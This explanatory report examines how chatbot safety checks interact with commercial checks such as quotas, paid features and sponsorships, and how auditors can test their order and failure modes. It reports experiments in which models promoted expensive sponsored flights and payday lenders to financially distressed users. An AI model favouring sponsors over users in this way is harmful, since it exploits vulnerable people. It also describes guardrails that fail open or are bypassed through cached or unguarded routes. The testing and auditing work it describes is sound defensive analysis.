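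In the flight experiment, a booking assistant was told that its site had sponsorship agreements with certain airlines. It had to choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700 with a similar schedule. In two further experiments, a general assistant had instructions to promote three sponsors. In one, the user asked about a maths problem that the model could solve itself, and the sponsors were study tools. In the other, the user described financial distress, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest.

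| Result | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| The same, after the user asked for a neutral comparison table first | 1.0% | 0% |
| Promoted a study tool the user didn't need | 68% | 31% |
| Promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress | 95.8% | 100% |

The contrast was clearest in GPT-4o, which promoted a study tool in only 4 of 100 trials but a payday lender in all 100. Perhaps it usually left out the study tool because it could solve the problem without one, but promoted the lender because a loan seemed relevant to someone who needed money. If so, a model that promotes sponsors based on relevance alone will do so most readily when the user is most vulnerable.

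The payday result depends on a rough measure, which counted any reply containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion, even if the reply warned against payday loans. The researchers estimated this overcount at below 2% after reading 30 random replies. One error in 30 would be 3.3%, so they must have found none, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Even if the overcount were 10%, the models would still have promoted the lender in the great majority of trials.

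The comparison table, which a user can request in about thirty tokens, nearly eliminated the sponsored flights because it put the prices side by side. Maier and colleagues don't expect price comparison or better-informed users to solve the payday case, and they conclude that solving it depends on the model's safety training. None of these experiments tested suicidal distress, which is different from financial distress. A model that refuses to mention a sponsor to a user who says they want to die might still recommend a lender if debt is the reason they want to die.

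### The lawsuits over Amazon's recommendations

Bereaved families challenged automated product suggestions before chatbots carried ads. In *McCarthy v. Amazon.com*, the parents of two teenagers sued Amazon after each teenager bought a toxic chemical from the site and used it to die by suicide. The parents alleged that Amazon kept selling the product despite knowing of earlier deaths, and that its recommendation system, which draws on what other customers buy, suggested further items that would assist a suicide.

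Such a system can make these suggestions without anyone intending it. Suppose 1,000 people buy a rarely sold product, and 50 of them intend to harm themselves and buy the same second item. If only 0.1% of all customers buy that item, it is fifty times as popular among buyers of the first product as among customers overall. Because this ratio, like the formula for a cost-based router, has no term for harm, a system that ranks items by it would suggest the second item to the next person who buys the first.

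Amazon argued that the chemical was a legal product with ordinary uses and that customers can misuse many such products. In June 2023, a federal judge in Seattle dismissed the case under Washington State's product liability law. The judge held that the product was not defective and that Amazon did not have to warn buyers further about a danger that was already clear. The decision did not settle the question, because the parents appealed and other families brought similar claims in Washington's state courts.

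The reasoning may protect a chatbot company less well. A shop has to guess why someone is buying an ordinary chemical, and most buyers have a harmless purpose, whereas a person may have told a chatbot that they want to die. An operator whose system received that statement and then displayed a dangerous product would find it harder to argue that it was only selling lawful goods to the public. OpenAI's exclusion of crisis conversations, if it works, prevents such displays.

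### What companion-chatbot laws require

Some American states now regulate what a chatbot must do when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service. Operators may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites.

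New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service when they detect either.

Neither law, as enacted, mentions usage limits. If a user of a companion app writes that they want to die and receives only a notice that their free messages have run out, the response contains no referral. On a plain reading, it therefore doesn't meet California's requirements for the operator's protocol when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The operator could reply that the law restricts chatbots from engaging with users, and that a chatbot that never received the message did not engage. This argument seems weak, because the requirement depends on what the user expresses, and the operator's software accepted the message before turning it away.

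New York's law requires a referral upon detection and reasonable efforts to detect. An operator might argue that it need not provide a referral when a quota check ends the request before the detector runs, but it would have trouble meeting the reasonable-efforts standard if it arranged its pipeline so that these messages never reached the detector.

The laws require a referral but not a particular order of checks, so a quota notice could appear first and still comply if the referral appears with it. A single screen with a crisis number above the limit notice would probably satisfy both laws, but a referral that appeared only after the user had paid would not.

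The order of the checks also affects the figures that operators report to the state. From July 2027, California's operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. If a quota check stops suicidal messages before detection, they will be missing from this count, just as harmful requests were missing from the log in the earlier worked example. An operator with a strict free limit could then report fewer crisis referrals than one that lets people keep talking.

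Coverage is also uncertain, because a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can sustain a friendly conversation over many sessions, but its maker could dispute that it is a companion. Anthropic has published user safety procedures whether or not a law requires them. It says these include responding to reports from users and third parties, separately from its automated detection, and assessing how specific and imminent a suicide risk is. A worried friend's report could reach Anthropic's staff even if a usage limit had blocked the user's own message, though probably not quickly.

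### Exempting crisis messages from limits

Hepburn argues that a chatbot should respond to a mental health emergency even when the user has reached their usage limit. One objection is that people would pretend to be in crisis to get free use. How serious this is depends on what the exemption gives them.

Suppose 1 million users reach their limit each day, 1,000 of them are in crisis, and each model reply costs half a cent. A detector that costs 0.02 cents per message catches 90% of those in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so it flags 10,890 people. The table compares four policies, first with nobody pretending to be in crisis and then with 5% of the other users pretending successfully. In the last row, each person who pretends receives 1,000 replies a day.

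| Response at the limit | Daily cost if nobody feigns | Daily cost if 5% feign |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis number on every limit notice | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| A fixed crisis message to flagged users | $200 | $200 |
| 20 further replies to flagged users | About $1,300 | About $6,200 |
| No limit for flagged users | Depends on use | More than $250,000 |

Under either of the fixed responses, a user gains nothing by feigning a crisis, because the response provides only a phone number. If users get 20 further replies, the operator pays about $1.40 per person in crisis reached when nobody feigns, and about $7 when 5% do. Only the unlimited exemption is expensive, and almost all of its cost comes from people who are not in crisis.

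The operator can also reduce the incentive to feign a crisis by using the extra replies only for support. Someone who wanted help with computer code would then receive sympathy and a helpline instead. This restriction needs testing, because Transluce found that models often carry out a requested task even when the conversation shows distress.

The option in the first row of the table needs no detector, so it also reaches the 100 people in crisis whom the detector misses. Even specialised products miss some disclosures. Common Sense Media found that Alongside, an app used in schools, labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". A detector that reads only the latest message would also miss someone who described a plan an hour ago and whose last message before the limit is "are you still there?" However, if every notice includes a number, nearly everyone who sees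 it will have no use for it, and regular users may stop noticing it.

A phone number alone may also be too little. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, told Hepburn that chatbots usually respond to a crisis by sending the person elsewhere. An abrupt referral could feel like a rejection to someone in the middle of a conversation, and a few more replies would give the chatbot time to encourage them to call.

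Unlimited replies are not clearly better for the user. Common Sense Media warns that constant reassurance from a chatbot can worsen some conditions, notably obsessive-compulsive disorder, and that the harm can grow with use. Briefly extending the usage limit and then referring the user to a person avoids some of this risk.

Feigning a crisis matters more when the app's response involves other people. In Common Sense Media's simulated crises, Alongside and a second school app, Sonar, had someone telephone the test account's guardian and notify the school within 15 minutes. False alarms there take up the time of people who may be needed elsewhere, but a student who feigns a crisis to get free messages also has their guardian called. A general chatbot that only shows a helpline number doesn't burden anyone in this way, so there is little reason to withhold the number from a user who might be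 pretending.

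## How to test the order of checks in a running system

The Reuters reporter asked Grok for a bikini picture, and Hepburn sent Claude's app a suicidal message. Each request could have triggered both a commercial check and a harm check. Both got a commercial reply, but a single reply can't show why it appeared. A full precedence test adds three comparison requests, which anyone with two suitable accounts can send. A company, or an auditor with access to its systems, can also read the service's records and break the harm check on purpose.

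### Four requests from two accounts

The tester needs one account that is allowed to use a feature, another that is not, and two requests that differ only in whether the harm check should flag them. Sending each request from each account gives four results. If both checks work, the tester can predict three of them.

| | Account with the feature | Account without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Answer | Sales message |
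| Flagged request | Refusal | Depends on which check takes priority |

The three predictable results are controls. If the account without the feature gets an answer to the harmless request, the feature is free on that route, as image editing was through the "edit image" button on X. If the account with the feature gets an answer to the flagged request, the harm check is missing or too weak, and the fourth request can't show where the check sits. Grok would often have failed this control on 9 January.

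When all three controls give the expected results, the tester can interpret the fourth reply.

| Reply to the flagged request from the account without the feature | What it implies | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The harm verdict takes priority | Whether the entitlement check also ran |
| Sales message | The entitlement check takes priority | Whether a harm check ran silently, and whether it left a record |
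| Refusal and sales message together | Both checks ran | Which ran first |
| Answer | Neither check stopped the request | Whether it came from a cache or another unguarded route |

The sales message is the hardest to interpret. Four designs could explain Grok's notice, and the controls rule out one of them, in which the harm check is too weak to recognise the request. But this assumes the check is equally strict for both accounts, and some providers set its strictness by customer.

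Response times can help detect a silent harm check. Suppose refusals take 600 milliseconds and sales messages take 50, whether or not the request is harmful. The classifier then probably didn't finish before the sales message went out, although it may have run afterwards. Usage records can help too. LangWatch meters every guardrail call, so a customer could see whether a request that the budget check rejected had added to the count.

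The same design works for quotas if the tester uses an account that has reached its limit instead of one that lacks the feature. To test crisis support, the tester uses a message that should bring up a helpline as the flagged request, and the correct reply is a referral instead of a refusal.

### Test strings instead of harmful content

The flagged request can be harmless. The operator and the tester can agree on an invented word that the harm check always flags. Antivirus companies have long used a similar method with the EICAR test file, a harmless 68-character string that their products report as a virus. In AISIX, an operator could add the word to a keyword guardrail. API7's sample configuration blocks the literal text "internal-project-codename", and any other phrase would work the same way.

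An agreed string avoids producing dangerous material, some of which is illegal to create even for a test. It also makes the source of a refusal clearer, because most models refuse many harmful requests themselves, even when no harm check runs. An invented word shouldn't trigger a model's own refusal, so any refusal the user gets almost certainly comes from a harm check.

The test string exercises only the check that recognises it. AISIX's keyword guardrails run inside the gateway and never call an outside service, so a keyword match doesn't show that an outside classifier also ran. The operator has to register the string with each harm check separately. The test shows where a check runs but doesn't measure how well it recognises real abuse.

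An operator could also cheat by giving the string special treatment. An outside auditor should therefore add a few requests that the service's rules forbid but do little damage, such as asking for the full lyrics of a song. A regulator that tests a service without the operator's cooperation has no agreed string and must rely on requests like these.

### From one pair to sixty tests

A service might have six checks that can determine the reply: login, entitlement, rate limit, budget, cache and harm. These form 15 pairs. If the service has four surfaces (a website, a phone app, an API and an account that replies in public), testing every pair on every surface takes 60 tests. Each surface needs its own tests because surfaces can behave differently, as they did when X applied its payment rule only to public replies.

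The tests can share their controls. On each surface, the tester sends 22 requests: one that triggers no checks, six that trigger one check each and 15 that trigger two each. The total is 88 requests. Only five of the 15 pairs include the harm check, so a tester interested only in harm needs 12 requests per surface, or 48 in total.

Some pairs of checks need preparation to test. To test the cache against the harm check, the tester asks a question containing the agreed string, the operator then forbids that string, and the tester repeats the question. If the stored answer comes back, the cache takes priority. Other pairs, such as the login and budget checks, may be impossible to test because a user who fails to log in usually has no budget to exhaust.

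Ten well-chosen comparisons are enough to sort six checks that always run in one fixed order. Comparing all 15 pairs also tests whether the order is fixed. Suppose the login check takes priority over the budget check and the budget check over the harm check, but the harm check takes priority over the login check. No single sequence can produce these results, so some requests must take a different route or some checks must run in parallel.

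### Verdict coverage

An operator can answer most of the questions that outside tests leave open. The first step is to list every route by which a reply can reach a user, including older interfaces, retries, fallbacks, cached answers, batch jobs, file downloads and tool calls. A list written from memory will probably miss some routes, so the operator should compare it with an independent record, such as the model provider's bill. If the bill includes model calls that the gateway never logged, those calls came through a route missing from the list.

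The operator then needs a rule that no final reply goes out until the request's record contains a harm verdict. The rule applies to sales messages and limit notices as well as answers. The following invented trace breaks the rule.

| Time | Step | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Request arrives | Phone app, text message |
| 3 ms | Login | Valid |
| 5 ms | Entitlement check | Plan includes chat |
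| 8 ms | Quota check | Limit reached |
| 9 ms | Final reply | Limit notice, status 429 |
| None | Harm check | No entry |

Every step that ran worked correctly, so an alarm triggered only by errors would not go off. The trace would look the same whether the user had asked for a recipe or described a suicide plan. Under the rule, a harm verdict would appear before the limit notice, and the service could add a crisis number when the verdict warranted one.

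Verdict coverage measures how often a service follows the rule:

coverage = final replies with a harm verdict recorded beforehand ÷ all final replies

In the worked example at the start, 10,000 people requested a paid feature and 6,000 of them lacked access to it. Coverage was 40% with the entitlement check first and 100% with the harm check first. If the operator kept the entitlement check first but also classified one in ten of the 6,000 requests after sending the sales message, 46% of all requests would eventually have a verdict. Coverage would stay at 40% because the extra verdicts would come too late to affect the reply.

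The operator has to measure coverage request by request, because dividing classifier runs by replies can give a wrong result. AISIX, for example, may record several guardrail runs for one streamed answer. Suppose a service sends 1,000 replies and checks 100 of them five times each, 500 once and 400 not at all. It has checked 60% of its replies, but dividing its 1,000 runs by 1,000 replies gives 100%.

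A missing error doesn't prove that a check ran either, as the unscreened Files routes in AISIX show. API7 warns that even on other routes, an empty bypass-reason field "does not prove every byte was screened". When AISIX scans the response to a batch request, it decodes the text as well as it can, and if some of the text is unreadable, it neither blocks the response nor records a bypass.

Each verdict should also include which text the check examined. In TrueFoundry's gateway, a caller can limit guardrails to the latest message, and most guardrails never receive the system prompt. AISIX has a similar setting for the latest turn, and its output checks normally skip the reasoning a model generates before its answer. A service could therefore have a verdict for every reply even though some of the text was never checked.

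Some gateways already collect much of the necessary data. TrueFoundry gives each guardrail its own entry in a request's trace, with start and end times, the result and what the guardrail found. It logs these traces for both blocked and successful requests. A reviewer can compare the time a guardrail finished with the time the reply went out.

The rule would make a service classify every stranger's message before login, which could cause the overload that early lightweight checks prevent. An operator can reasonably exempt failed logins and rate-limit rejections, as long as the published figures still include them. Reporting coverage separately for each type of reply, such as 100% for answers, 0% for limit notices and 0% for failed logins, is more useful than reporting an average of 93%. The separate figures show that messages rejected by the rate limit were never classified, and some of those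 may come from people in crisis.

### Deliberate failure tests

High coverage during normal operation doesn't show what happens when the harm check fails. According to API7, an outside guardrail may return no decision because the gateway can't reach it, it takes too long, or its provider limits or rejects the call. A custom guardrail may also return a verdict that AISIX can't read. A tester can cause each of these failures on purpose.

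| Test | How to cause the failure | Faults to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the harm check | Block the network connection to it | Requests pass unchecked |
| Delay it | Hold its verdict until after the gateway's time limit | The answer goes out first, and the gateway discards the late verdict |
| Exhaust its quota | Send calls beyond its limit, or imitate its "too many requests" error | Retries add more load, or only some requests get a verdict |
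| Return a malformed result | Replace the verdict with an empty or incomplete one | The program treats a missing verdict as "not harmful" |

Testing with the malformed result can reveal a fault that the other tests miss. Suppose a program blocks a request when the field "flagged" contains "true". If the field is missing, the request passes, even if the program correctly refuses requests when the connection fails. A program that looks for Azure's error object under the wrong field name runs a similar risk.

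In each test, the tester should send a harmless request and the agreed string, and record the exact text the user sees, the status code, the delay and the log entry. The harmless request shows how the failure affects ordinary users. If the string reaches the model, the service has failed open.

The log entry matters because an outage can look like abuse. When an AISIX guardrail fails closed, the gateway's metrics record the main result as "blocked", the same as for a forbidden request. A separate label gives the cause of the failure, but an operator who counted only blocked requests could mistake a broken classifier for a rise in harmful messages.

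Prompts and answers need separate tests because most AISIX guardrails that call an outside service have a failure setting for each, so testing four failures takes eight tests per route. Very long answers need another test. For guardrails with adjustable buffers, AISIX by default holds up to 262,144 bytes of a streamed answer, or roughly 40,000 English words, and blocks anything longer. An operator can choose to release the text instead, but AISIX doesn't record this as a bypass, so someone has to look at what the user received to notice it.

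These tests are safest to run on a copy of the service, because a check that fails open would otherwise expose real users. But the copy may have different settings, so the operator should repeat the most important tests on the live service with the failure limited to the tester's account. After restoring the harm check, the tester should send the same requests again in case the cache has stored an unchecked answer.

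### What 300 clean trials show

One precedence test can reveal a fixed order, but it can easily miss an occasional failure. Suppose the harm check fails on a share *p* of requests. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

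For 300 trials, the result is 0.99%. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, fewer than one in twenty series of that length would finish without a failure. For large *n*, the result is close to 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A limit of 1% may still be far too high. For a service with 10 million requests a day, it allows up to about 100,000 failures a day. In the earlier outage example, Azure's filter failed on 0.1% of requests. At that rate, 300 trials would show no failures 74% of the time. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6% and also gives the tester a specific failure to investigate.

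The limit applies separately to each combination of checks and surface. A tester who spread 300 requests evenly over the 60 tests would have only five trials of each, too few to rule out a failure rate of 45%. Running 300 trials of each test would take 18,000 requests. An operator could concentrate on the routes where a failure would do the most damage.

Making the trials independent is harder than running enough of them. If the tester sends the same text 300 times, the cache may answer 299 of the requests, so the series is little more than one trial. If all the requests go out in five minutes, they will probably miss an outage that lasts nine hours a year. And if the operator has given a new version to 5% of accounts, 300 requests from one account may never reach it. Testers should vary the wording, accounts, regions and time of day.

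### Why a configuration change voids the result

The results of the 300 trials apply only to the system as it was tested. If the operator then moves the cache ahead of the harm check, the old trials provide no evidence about the new order. Combining them with new trials would also be wrong, because the formula assumes the same failure rate throughout.

Some changes affect safety without looking like changes to a harm check. For instance, adding a model entry in AISIX can remove a filter from that model. A software update can have a similar effect even if nobody edits the configuration. Older versions of AISIX ignored the fail-open setting on keyword and personal-data guardrails. API7 warns that if someone switched the setting on before upgrading, those guardrails will start to let unreadable requests through afterward. In another update, AISIX stopped scanning model-generated reasoning in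 places where it had done so by accident, so some responses that it used to block now pass.

Each test result should therefore include the date, the software version and a copy of the configuration. The 88 requests are few enough to send automatically after every release. The operator can send a longer series after any change to the checks, their order or the routes. Outside providers can update a classifier without the operator's involvement, so some tests should also run on a schedule.

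### Ofcom's behavioural audit of X and Grok

Ofcom has used its own accounts to examine X and Grok. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* dates the announcement to 17 February 2026, about five weeks after Ofcom opened its investigation into X. The research was due to take place in February and March. According to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), which the regulator keeps up to date, its researchers would access X through accounts and devices that Ofcom managed, record what they observed, and keep contact with other users to a minimum.

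By then, the Grok account had both a payment rule and a ban on bikini edits of real people, so a researcher with a free account and a paying one could have run all four requests. The notice doesn't mention paying accounts, list the prompts or give the number of requests, so it is unclear whether Ofcom tested the order of the checks.

The audit covered X and "Grok on X", but not Grok's separate website. Digital Policy Alert reports that Ofcom determined on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation.

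In October, Ofcom reported that in certain circumstances, accounts that X had not verified as belonging to adults could still reach pornography behind its age gate. An age gate is a kind of entitlement check, and a researcher with an unverified account could find this kind of fault.

The published record doesn't establish whether the audit uncovered the fault. Ofcom attributes the finding to "evidence obtained to date" and doesn't mention the audit. The audit may have contributed, but the fault could equally have come to light in information that Ofcom gathered using its formal powers. Ofcom says the fault was "not directly related" to the reported ways of accessing Grok, so the fault is not evidence about the order of Grok's checks.

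Two later projects are separate from the February and March audit. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) describes an August study of Instagram, Facebook, X and Telegram, intended to support the regulator's wider priorities. Ofcom also planned summer and autumn research on what child accounts see on X, which it said it would conduct separately from the investigation.

Testers need a list of routes because some faults, like the age-check fault, appear only under specific conditions. If an age gate works on the main page but fails on another, 300 clean trials on the main page will not reveal the failure.

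A newer Ofcom project comes closer to a two-by-two test. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026), published in June, says researchers will create accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and for adults on chatbots including ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and Talkie. They will follow a structured protocol and record how each chatbot responds. If they send the same harmless and harmful prompts from both kinds of account, they will have all four combinations of prompt and account, with age in place of payment. Ofcom expects to finish by the end of 2026 and publish its findings shortly afterwards. A separate project examines how paid APIs for search and generative AI respond to queries that could produce content harmful to children.

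For some other compliance tests, Ofcom plans to use accounts that nobody can trace to it. This makes it harder for a company to recognise the testers and treat them differently.

### What audits under the Digital Services Act require

The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. Its articles on audit methods give auditors the access they would need to test the order of checks, measure verdict coverage and deliberately cause failures, but do not require them to do any of these.

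A company must explain to its auditor how the relevant algorithmic systems work and interact, and provide access to data, staff, computer systems and test environments. The regulation defines a test broadly, as "measurements, experiments or other checks", which could include a precedence test. Its introductory notes mention logs, simulated environments, live systems and adversarial testing. Under these notes, auditors of chat functions built on large language models should first assess the company's own controls, then choose tests based on how robust those controls are.

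An auditor must always test a company's internal controls, which are its own measures for monitoring and ensuring compliance. The auditor must also test compliance directly where there are reasonable doubts or where the auditor thinks it necessary. If a company relied on a rule that every reply needs a harm verdict, the auditor would have to test that rule. Without such a rule, the auditor might not examine the order of checks at all. Auditors therefore tend to look most closely at companies that have already written down what their systems should do.

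The regulation sets no minimum number of trials, but it requires auditors to reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which it defines as high but not absolute, and to justify the size of any sample. They must also consider any personalisation and any changes to the service during the audited period. An auditor who ran 300 trials in March would therefore have to consider whether a new version in June made them unrepresentative. Errors in a company's test environment count as misstatements, even if unintentional, so a copy of the service that ran its checks in the wrong order could mislead the audit and count as a misstatement.

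Auditors still have to decide for themselves what a good test looks like. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) argues that without shared standards, the credibility of these audits depends on auditors consistently turning tests into transparent, evidence-based methods. Outsiders may not see all of that evidence. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined only the public versions of four reports from the first round of audits, about 180 pages in total.

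The audits of X show how slowly this process can reach a new feature. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions in several areas, including the management of systemic risks, and that X then changed auditors. The later audit report from X (2025) lists the auditor's test procedures and results in an appendix. It covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, so it does not cover the image editing that xAI added to Grok on X in December 2025.

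Each audit must start where the previous one ended, so the next one should cover the period of the subscription notice. Its auditor must compare how X addressed risks before and after it introduced particular safety measures. X called its payment rule an extra layer of protection, so the auditor could ask what the rule achieved. The answer may depend on whether the auditor treats Grok as part of X's service, since X did not assess Grok in its published risk reports.

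ChatGPT will soon be subject to the same audits. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that these duties will apply to ChatGPT's search function, but that whether they apply to ordinary chat is unsettled. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. They also say OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in the risk assessment.

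If the audit doesn't cover chat, it may not cover the limit notices users see there either, including those sent in reply to a suicidal message. The first audited period begins four months after the Commission notified OpenAI. The auditor then has up to a year to complete the report, so it may not be ready until around the end of 2027.
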